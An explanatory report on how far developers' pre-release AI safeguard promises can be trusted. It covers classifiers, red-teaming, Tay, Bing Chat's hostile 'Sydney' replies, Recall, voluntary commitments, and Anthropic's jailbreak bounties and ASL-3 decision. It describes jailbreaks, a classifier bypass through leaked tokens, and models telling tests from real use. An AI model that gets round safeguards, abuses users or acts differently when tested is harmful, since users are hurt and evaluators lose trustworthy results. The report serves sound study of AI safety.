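# Can a developer's promise of AI safeguards be trusted before release? The record of safeguards shipped ahead of their testing

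## What a safeguard is, and the difference between promised, built, tested and proven in use

AI safeguards are technical measures meant to stop an AI product from giving harmful help or doing harmful things itself. They can make a chatbot decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, block an image generator from producing sexual pictures of real people, or stop a coding agent (an AI system that carries out computer tasks on its own) before it wipes a customer's files. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually announce these measures together with the product. Some have already survived serious attempts to break them, while others are still only plans that engineers are working on when the product goes on sale.

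From outside, it is hard to tell whether a safeguard has been built or only promised. On launch day, a hospital thinking of buying the product, a regulator and a worried parent all have much the same evidence, which is the developer's statement that a safeguard exists or is coming. How much that statement is worth depends largely on the kind of safeguard and how far the work has got, and the developer knows both far better than anyone else. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know what safety problems came up during development and how their models did in internal tests, while much of this stays unpublished. There are good reasons to withhold some of this, since a full account of a filter also helps people who want to get round it, but buyers are still left relying on the developer's word.

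### The usual layers

Large developers tend to use several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) groups them by whether they are added while the developer trains the model, added when it turns the model into a product, or run after release.

The earliest safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Typically, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers that rate well. The safeguard is then part of the model and is present wherever the model is used. But the model has only the current conversation to work from, and normally has no information about who is asking or what the same person asked last week from another account. *Second Key Update* adds that developers find it hard to specify the behaviour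 they want precisely enough for a model to show it across the full range of real uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, treats training as the first line of defence and judges it not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

Developers therefore add a classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. According to the Gemini paper, such classifiers are now standard on the most advanced models, though they add some delay and computing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one arrangement fairly fully. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra is the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Fast classifiers first check whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.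 If any of them flags it, a slower model, trained to reason about safety rules, sorts the answer by type of threat and blocks it if it is high-risk. This saves computing because most conversations skip the slow check, but so does a dangerous exchange that none of the fast classifiers flags.

A classifier works from text, which is often ambiguous: a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can type the same sentence. Wherever the developer sets the threshold, the classifier will let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones, which are called false positives. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured both kinds of error on Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. A working biologist would notice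 that increase, and complaints of this sort give developers a continuing reason to loosen a safeguard after release.

Account monitoring looks at activity over a longer period. Someone who makes forty slightly worrying requests over a month may never trip a classifier that judges each exchange alone, but the pattern across the account is clear. Monitoring is weaker when another company builds an app on OpenAI's model, because OpenAI deals with that company's account and can single out an end user only if the company passes along an identifier. Astra also has a monitor for what the model does when it works as an agent. OpenAI acknowledges that this monitor may miss bad behaviour and that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes.

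Bans follow from monitoring, and they are less effective the easier it is to open a new account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs them with identity checks. OpenAI itself calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool that can also affect people doing legitimate defensive work.

The last layer limits who gets access at all. A developer may reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted laboratories or security firms. This is the only layer that screens people before they send a request, and it depends entirely on the vetting and on approved users keeping their accounts secure and staying within what they asked permission for. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models and their safeguards, uses slightly different categories. It separates system safeguards,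 which act on people who already have access, from access safeguards, which keep people out, and adds maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working over time. Announcements tend to focus on the first two, but whether a launch-day description is still true six months later depends on the third.

The deployed configuration is the specific combination of model, classifiers and settings that users get, and it greatly affects what the system will do. On a set of tasks that required building a working demonstration of a software attack, Astra completed 2.4% under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access tier for vetted security defenders. The claim that Astra refuses to write exploits is therefore nearly true under standard access but false under Daybreak Blue.

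Safeguard test results may not apply to the product people use. OpenAI discloses that it ran the main refusal tests in the Astra system card on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in the product, so the results may understate the protection users get. Adding up separate results for each layer is no substitute for testing the whole system. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found, on small, older open models, that measuring safeguards one at a time did not predict how they would behave together. A business that builds on someone else's model also creates a new configuration. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a US digital-rights group, warned in comments on draft US guidance that a developer's guardrails may not carry over to a buyer's application.

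### Four states, and one invented filter

Suppose a company sells a writing assistant to small businesses and announces that the assistant will include a filter against scam letters, the kind in which someone poses as a bank and asks for a password.

When the developer announces the filter, it is only promised. It exists as a paragraph in a press release and a line in a project plan. The two engineers who were going to build it may leave to fix the billing system, and the assistant may launch on schedule without it. Or they may build it for the website but never connect it to the programming interface through which other firms use the same assistant, so for those firms' customers the filter is still only promised.

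Suppose the engineers do finish the filter. They train a classifier on 5,000 old scam letters, switch it on everywhere and confirm that it blocks a few examples. The filter is now built, and their check shows that it runs. But nobody has tested whether it would stop a person who is trying to get past it, or counted how many genuine bank letters it blocks.

So the company hires an outside team for two weeks of red-teaming, which means testing a safeguard by having people or programs try to defeat it. The team looks for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, and gets 12 of 400 scam letters through. The engineers fix the holes, and the team returns with new attempts and gets 2 through. The filter also blocks 9 of 300 genuine letters. The filter has now been tested, but the results cover only one version of it, used with one model, during those two weeks.

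Conditions change once customers are using the filter. By summer the fraudsters have moved on to fake parcel notices, which appeared in neither the training letters nor the tests. Bank clerks complain about blocked mail, and somebody turns down the filter's sensitivity. A newer model replaces the old one. Any of these changes can invalidate the test result without anyone noticing. To claim that the filter is working in use, the company needs samples of the letters that went through, reports from banks, and new attacks on the version now running. It also has to keep collecting this evidence, because a safeguard that has been proven in use can still stop working at any time.

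Specialists make similar distinctions. UK AISI asks developers separately for a safeguards plan, evidence that the safeguards suffice, and a schedule for reassessing them after launch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats defining a system's purpose, building the system and verifying it as separate areas of work. A developer can combine its plans and evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence for each claim, that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

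Announcements often describe safeguards at several stages at once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, reported a finished test in which the model refused 91.5% of requests on one set of cyber jailbreaks. It also mentioned a new wave of red-teaming that was still under way, and a common rating system for jailbreaks that OpenAI and its industry partners had yet to define. For more detail on the safeguard tests, it referred readers to a system card that OpenAI had not yet published. None of this is improper, and the announcement is franker than most. But "the safeguards are tested" would be an inaccurate summary of it, because only some of the work it describes was finished.

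### Why a passed test settles so little

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, so anyone can copy one person's discovery. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition and count a jailbreak as universal only if it yields the same answers that unrestricted access would. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* uses a less demanding one, techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful request categories, and states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. If nobody has broken a safeguard, that usually reflects how long people have tried. Safeguards are still not equally weak, because the expert effort needed to find a universal jailbreak varied hugely between developers and types of request.

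It is especially easy to read too much into a fixed test, which uses the same prompts each time. In OpenAI's static jailbreak test for Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. Attacker programs had written those prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so a low score for an earlier model was to be expected, as OpenAI notes. Astra's score measures only how well it resists attacks aimed largely at its predecessors, whereas attackers after launch will target Astra itself. To address this, OpenAI drew half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training and ran a second test in which attackers adjust to the model's replies.

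Attackers can also try more than once. *Second Key Update* gives developer-reported figures on prompt injection, an attack that feeds a model inputs written to get round its safeguards. For models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. A safeguard that stops 93% of single attempts would do that badly if the attempts were independent, because its chance of stopping all ten would be 0.93 to the tenth power, or about 48%. Real attackers learn from each failure, so assuming independence overstates that chance.

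The product may change after testing. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists some changes that matter, including a new interface that lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), new software for running models as agents, and newly discovered ways round the safeguards. Even small changes can matter. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

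Most ordinary users are not attacking the product, but they ask vague questions, leave out important facts, and use it for jobs its makers never considered. In a medical study that the 2026 report also cites, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Testing in realistic conditions helps, but some models now distinguish a test from real use, which makes even realistic tests harder to trust than they were a few years ago.

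### Three ways a promise fails

A promised safeguard can let something harmful through for quite different reasons, though the user sees the same bad answer each time. The cases from 2016 onwards can be grouped by cause.

In some cases, the developer announced a safeguard, released the product without it, and then either postponed the safeguard or dropped it. Red-teaming could not have helped, because there was no safeguard to test. It is more useful to ask whether the developer said plainly at launch that the safeguard was missing.

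In other cases the safeguard existed, but nobody had tried to defeat it in the form that users received. This group includes cases where the developer tested something other than what failed, such as last month's model, or the website when the harm came through the programming interface. A few days of competent red-teaming before release might well have found the weakness.

The hardest cases are safeguards that the developer built and tested in the deployed configuration, but that still failed. Sometimes the testers missed the weakness, or it appeared only after release. Sometimes they found it, but the developer judged the remaining risk acceptable and released the system anyway. Telling these cases apart requires the test reports and their dates, which outsiders seldom have. Bengio and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, there were no standardised external audits of whether developers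 keep to their own published safety frameworks.

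## 2016 to 2024: chatbots repaired after launch, and the first written promises to test

Three of the early cases come from one company, Microsoft, which each time explained in public what had gone wrong.

### Tay

On Wednesday 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Tay used racial slurs and called feminism a "cancer", and Microsoft took it offline in less than 24 hours, according to Matsakis (2023) in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*. By Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised for Tay's "offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

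Lee wrote that his team had built filters for Tay, run user studies and stress-tested the bot before its release. *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability?* (Durusau, 2016) reprints the passage in which he said Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not list the abuses Microsoft had prepared for, so outsiders cannot judge how unusual this attack was. Still, a bot open to anyone on Twitter was always likely to attract organised pranksters, and they succeeded in less than a day.

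Microsoft dealt with the problem by removing the product. It had little to lose because the product was an experiment with no paying customers, but it had much more at stake the next time.

### Bing Chat

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft (2023) opened a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI did not release to the public until March.

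Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), last updated that April, describes the company's safety work. Testing began in late summer 2022, when Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed the model without added safeguards, trying to get harmful answers out of it. Specialists from several fields then red-teamed the Bing application itself over many rounds. Other testers looked for ordinary faults without trying to break the system.

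People can test only a limited number of conversations by hand, so Microsoft also automated part of the work. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and a chatbot used them to play the user in conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations, following guidelines Microsoft had adapted from those its linguists used. The team revised the guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with people's, and used the labels to calculate how well Bing held back harmful content. The method is careful, but Microsoft's account of it includes no failure rates, and a reader cannot tell how Bing scored before launch or what score would have delayed it.

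Within days of launch, users found that the chatbot became hostile or strange in long conversations and sometimes called itself Sydney, an old internal code name. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* wrote about his disturbing exchange with it. A little over a week after launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* traced the problem to chats of 15 or more questions, in which the model could lose track of which question it was answering or take on the tone of a person provoking it. On 17 February, ten days after launch, Microsoft limited chats to five turns (one question and one reply each) per session and 50 per day. It said that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

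Microsoft did not think it could have found the fault earlier. In *The new Bing and Edge*, published the following week, it described long, intricate sessions as "not something we would typically find with internal testing" and said the purpose of a limited preview was to find such cases. This defence has some merit. Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would use a search engine for entertainment, some of them for two hours at a time, and the waiting list did limit how many people saw the fault.

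But long conversations are ordinary, and the simulated users that Microsoft describes could have carried on past the fifteenth question. Some real users had also complained already, in posts that Matsakis found on a Microsoft forum from the company's 2022 tests in India. The chatbot had told one user she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that the bot needed to be removed or fixed completely. The customer service representative on the forum did not seem to understand what the users were talking about.

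Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, had tweeted that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year without a complaint of this kind. Matsakis reported that he later admitted his team's analysis had missed some. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the chat feature in India had started in late 2020 on earlier models and that its lessons had informed the new Bing. The posts therefore don't prove that anyone saw the February version fail before launch, but they suggest that the company had a warning about this kind of behaviour on its own forum and that it had not reached Parakhin.

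According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn't ready*, OpenAI had also suggested that Microsoft move more slowly, partly because the chatbot might give inaccurate or unhinged answers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *Wired* that the company had not launched on the first day he saw GPT-4, because it had to build a "safety harness". Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI could still have thought the product needed more work after the months Microsoft spent on it.

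Users asked for longer chats, and within a week Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. By 1 June they were 30 and 300, as Windows Central reported in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. A turn limit keeps most users out of the long chats in which the model misbehaves, but it leaves the model unchanged. Each increase therefore needs new evidence that the model can handle longer chats. When Microsoft announced the first increase, it cited user demand and usage data but published no test of the model's behaviour.

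Microsoft changed how it reviews products. By October 2023 it had a joint board with OpenAI to review frontier models (the most advanced ones) before release, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, a summary in a database of AI policy documents. It also centralised the approval of generative AI products, and its *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* describes reviews before, during and after a launch. Automated testing has improved too. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, include attackers that adjust to the model's replies, unlike fixed templates. Bing's early behaviour is a poor guide to current chatbots, but it remains a good example of users having conversations that testers had not expected or covered.

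### Recall

On 20 May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes snapshots of the screen so the owner can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to include it on new PCs from 18 June. The main safeguard was protecting the archive of snapshots, which could hold years of private messages and bank pages. Microsoft said Recall encrypted the snapshots and kept them on the device.

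Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, got hold of Recall before it went on sale. He ran it for about a week on a computer without the special chip it officially required, then published *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*. He needed only an off-the-shelf program to steal the data, and Microsoft's own security software detected that program too late to save it. Willison (2024), a software developer who summarised the finding on 1 June, considered the security and privacy implications enormous, because malware now had one small target containing a huge amount of valuable information.

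Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) mentions early internal testing, but the only results it reports are about how people liked to use the feature. A reporter whom Siegler quotes wrote that Microsoft had developed Recall in secret and had not tested it publicly with Windows Insiders, the volunteers who normally try unfinished versions of Windows. The reporter also wrote that Microsoft had identified some of the security issues and had been working on changes in recent months. If that is right, the company may well have announced the June date knowing that the safeguards were unfinished.

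Microsoft repaired Recall in stages. On 7 June it announced that Recall would stay off unless the owner turned it on, that owners would have to prove they were present before searching it, and that the snapshots would stay encrypted until they did. It also encrypted the search index, so the word "encrypted" in the original promise had evidently not covered everything worth stealing. On 13 June, five days before the launch, Microsoft withdrew Recall from the new PCs and said that Insiders would get it first, "in the coming weeks". GeekWire reported that this release had slipped to October, and on 31 October Microsoft announced that it needed more time.

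*Update on Recall security and privacy architecture*, which Microsoft published in September 2024, describes how the company rebuilt the feature, moving the sensitive processing into an isolated area of memory that even an administrator cannot open. Microsoft's internal attack team had spent months on design reviews and penetration testing (trying to break in, as an attacker would), and an outside security firm had done its own review and penetration test. Under the original schedule, customers would have been using Recall for three months before Microsoft published any of this.

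Recall arrived almost a year late, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft Recall Criticised Again As New Tool Exposes Potential Data Risks*. In March 2026 Alexander Hagenah, a security specialist based in Switzerland, sent Microsoft a tool that he says can still extract Recall's data. The tool works without administrator rights but has to run as the logged-in user. Microsoft replied that this falls within Recall's documented security design, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

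The two sides mostly disagree about what Microsoft promised. In 2024 the company wrote that its design "restricts attempts by latent malware" to take advantage of the owner's sign-in. Microsoft can fairly point out that "restricts" is weaker than "prevents". But malware commonly runs as the logged-in user, so an ordinary buyer would most want the safeguard to cover that case.

Unlike Tay and Bing Chat, Recall did not reach customers in its faulty form. That was partly luck, since it depended on an outsider obtaining the software early. The new review board might not have helped, because it dealt with frontier models and the fault was in how a Windows feature stored its data.

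### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, between the Bing and Recall launches, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the wording of the first commitment, which concerns testing. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, under a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" regime that would draw on independent experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope". They would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, models' ability to use tools, control physical equipment and copy themselves, and societal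 risks such as bias.

The July text limited "within scope" to models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model as capable as GPT-4 without triggering the promise. The September version changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. Neither version would have applied to Recall, which was a new use of AI on a laptop rather than a more powerful model.

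The commitment also sets no pass mark. It doesn't specify how many testers are enough, how long they should have or what a company should do if they find a serious problem. A company could red-team a model, discover that its safeguards fail, release it anyway and still claim to have kept the commitment.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, go further than the White House text by connecting testing to the decision to release. The signatories agreed to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system", and to consider how well their mitigations work. They also agreed to define thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds. The signatories also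 included companies outside the United States, such as Mistral AI in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu.ai in China.

Both documents were voluntary and carried no penalties, though laws have since made some similar duties compulsory.

### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues checked whether companies could show that they had kept the White House promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items taken from the original text and scored all sixteen companies on every item. A company earned a point if its public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence. For items about a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

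The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The results by commitment were very uneven.

| White House commitment | Average score in Wang and colleagues |
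|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance (marking AI-made content) | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account checks. The paper contains two different averages for this commitment because Palantir scores zero in the text but full marks in the table. Either average is the lowest score on the list.

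The red-teaming score is the most relevant one here. Seven of the sixteen companies had published evidence of internal red-teaming and eight of external red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their tests covered all the risk areas in the commitment. On public reporting, all sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps market them, but just five published safety evaluations.

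A low score does not show that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues counted public disclosure, which the companies had promised only in the commitment on public reporting. A company might test thoroughly and publish nothing, and it may have a sound reason to keep details of its model-weight security private. The 35% for red-teaming therefore measures how much testing an outsider could confirm, and the true amount may well be higher.

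The scores can also overstate what companies did. The 92% for watermarking includes full marks for several companies that made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Meta received its point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Because items were scored yes or no, a week of red-teaming could earn the same credit as six months. The study also cannot establish whether the commitments changed anything, since some of these companies might have done the same work without them.

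Even with those limits, the study is a strong argument against accepting a company's own summary of its record. Salesforce, for instance, counted its bug bounty programme (payments to outsiders who report flaws) towards the commitment without saying that the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what evidence would show they had been met and require companies to report on it publicly. They single out a page where Anthropic lists what it has done on each of its commitments, though they don't treat it as proof that the company has met them.

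### Media Manager, a promise with a date

A promise with a delivery date is easier to check. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let writers, artists and other rights holders tell the company which works they owned and whether it could use them for training. OpenAI said it aimed to have the tool in place by 2025, but it had not released it when the year began.

Media Manager was meant to protect people's rights over their work, so it is not a safeguard in the same sense as a classifier that blocks bomb recipes. But OpenAI announced it and did not deliver it on time, which is the simplest of the failures described earlier. The delay also hurt the people Media Manager was supposed to help. Authors could block OpenAI's web crawler from their own sites, but not from copies of their work on other sites. A control that arrives after training is less useful than one that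 arrives before, because it is hard to remove a work from a finished model.

### How long testers get

Neither the White House promises nor the Seoul promises set a minimum time for testing. About half a year passed between GPT-4's first red-teaming in late summer 2022 and its public release in March 2023, although Bing's preview users had the model a month before then.

Later accounts describe much shorter testing periods. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o, its new flagship model, into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous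 capabilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The most recent figure comes from Chris Canal, the head of EquiStamp, an independent evaluator of AI models. In July 2026 he told Axios, for *AI's alarming new skill*, that outside evaluators' time with a model before launch had shrunk from about five weeks to as little as five days. The article does not link the five-day figure to a particular developer or include a company's reply. Canal's firm also has a commercial interest in longer evaluations. Five days is the shortest period he described, so it may not be typical.

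These figures measure different things, so they don't show that testing has shrunk from six months to five days. The six months for GPT-4 includes the developers' own work, the week for GPT-4o refers to OpenAI's internal tests, and Canal is talking about access for outsiders. Still, the accounts come from different people in different years and all suggest that testing time is getting shorter, and the companies' replies dispute the harm more than the timing.

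Automation is a reasonable answer to part of the problem. An attack program, once written, can run thousands of attempts overnight, far more cheaply than people could. It helps less with a failure like Bing's, where the testers had not thought to try very long conversations, or with a capability that takes a skilled person two months to notice. Short deadlines probably do the most harm after testers find the first flaw. Five days may be enough to find one, but the developer then has to fix it, and the testers need time to attack the fix before release.

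## 2025: what testers found before release and what outsiders found after it

In 2024 Anthropic paid outsiders to spend two months attacking a safeguard it did not yet use in any product. The safeguard was a pair of classifiers meant to stop the company's Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. During 2025 Anthropic published how it trained the classifiers, how long they resisted attack and how people eventually beat them, so they are a good case for judging how much serious testing can establish.

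### How the classifiers learn

The method that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* is named after its "constitution", a list of written rules about which content the classifiers should allow and which they should block. Anthropic's own summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives an example in which the rules allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas.

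Anthropic starts with a "helpful-only" model, which has never had refusal training. This model writes requests in every category of the constitution and then answers them, which produces labelled examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. Another model removes the cases where the first model refused by accident. To get more examples, the researchers translate and reword the existing ones, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They also add harmless requests collected from contractors, so that the classifiers learn what ordinary questions look like. If a new danger appears, the team can edit the constitution and generate new examples quickly.

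The researchers then fine-tune two language models on this material. The input classifier checks the user's request. The output classifier checks Claude's answer as it appears, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and cuts the answer off if it looks dangerous. Each label in the training data applies to a whole answer, but the output classifier has to assess an unfinished one, so at each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The training penalises wrong estimates at every token.

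At the start of training, the estimate at each token stands on its own. Over the first three-quarters of training, the researchers gradually replace it with the highest estimate so far. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores at successive tokens, and ω is a weight that rises from 0 to 1, the prediction after T tokens is

(1 − ω) × s_T + ω × max(s₁, …, s_T)

The maximum score matches real use, where the classifier cannot take back a decision to stop an answer. Training on the maximum alone can be unstable because the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token, so the team phases it in slowly.

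### Two months of attacks on a prototype

Anthropic ran the bug bounty with HackerOne, a company that organises them. It invited 405 of the 800 people who applied, and about 183 became active, which meant sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. They attacked a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Everyone had the same ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that got all ten answered. A grading model compared each answer with what the helpful-only model would have written, and passed those that scored at least half as well. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

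No participant got answers to all ten questions. Nine of the 113 reports succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. The researchers' best estimate of the effort is 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why the paper's title refers to thousands of hours. They based the estimate on usage logs adjusted to match the hours participants reported, which they warn may be overstated.

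One report that first looked like a universal jailbreak turned out to involve a programming error, which let up to 128 more tokens of an answer reach the participant after the output classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count it as a success because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable for a study of classifiers, but a customer would still have received the dangerous text. The researchers sensibly conclude that testers should attack the surrounding software too.

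Willison (2025), the developer who had summarised the Recall finding, was disappointed that the contest asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues in effect reply that making such a weapon takes many steps and a beginner needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Suppose there are ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each, roughly the best participant's rate. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. Their paper gives a fuller version of this calculation, which also allows for partial answers, but only as an illustration.

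The calculation is fair for the beginners they had in mind. It is much less reassuring about a trained chemist who needs help with one difficult step, or anyone who can look up the missing answers elsewhere. The questions also varied in difficulty, with the safeguards failing on the hardest in four reports and on the easiest in more than 30. A different choice of questions could therefore have produced a noticeably different result.

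The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which ruled it out as a product. Most of the refused requests were almost certainly not about weapons.

### The version people could use

Anthropic then built a more practical version by adding many more harmless categories to the constitution, resetting the classifiers' blocking thresholds, and basing the classifiers on a smaller model. This version covered only chemical weapons, and Anthropic tested it with automated attacks instead of human testers. According to Anthropic, 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Sharma and colleagues report a similar result on 5,681 attempts built from techniques kept out of the classifiers' training.

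The classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would see more of them than the average suggests. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader CBRN rules, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

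In another comparison, the researchers ran a random tenth of the bounty prompts against several set-ups and found that refusal training provided little of the protection. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against the helpful-only model. The rate was probably this low because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. Refusal training reduced the rate only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

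The strict prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack, but the figures on low overhead come from the later version. Sharma and colleagues keep the two results separate in their text, though someone who reads only the headlines might think one safeguard achieved both.

### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This time attackers had to get the model to answer eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to get answers to all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

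The defence held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh, four entrants cleared every level. Anthropic judged that one of them, a two-person team, had found a universal jailbreak, and it considered another entrant's jailbreak borderline. By its count, 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours in total on more than 300,000 chats. It paid the four winners $55,000 in all, more than it had offered.

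Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, published in May 2025, estimates that each winner needed at least 33 hours and that the average was 50. Even people who had already passed seven questions spent three hours or more on the eighth, so their methods did not automatically work on a new question. Their answers were usually less complete than an unguarded model's, although they scored slightly higher on average on the second question. Anthropic notes that entrants moved on as soon as they passed, so the scores may understate what they could have extracted.

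The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told entrants whether an answer was good enough, which a would-be poisoner could learn only in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live product it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers. But 50 hours is not much for a determined group, and someone given a finished jailbreak can skip most of that work.

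### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 decision

Three months later Anthropic had to decide whether the classifiers were good enough to rely on. Its self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections, graded by AI Safety Level (ASL), for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* records that every earlier Claude model had launched under ASL-2, which includes training models to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-3 applies to a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use such weapons. It requires Anthropic to protect the model's weights better and to make the product "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" those abilities.

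Anthropic did not know whether Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had reached that point. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tasks, and that some outside testers found its behavior qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Because the company could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3, it had the protections in place on launch day as a precaution and reserved the right to remove them if further evaluation showed they were unnecessary.

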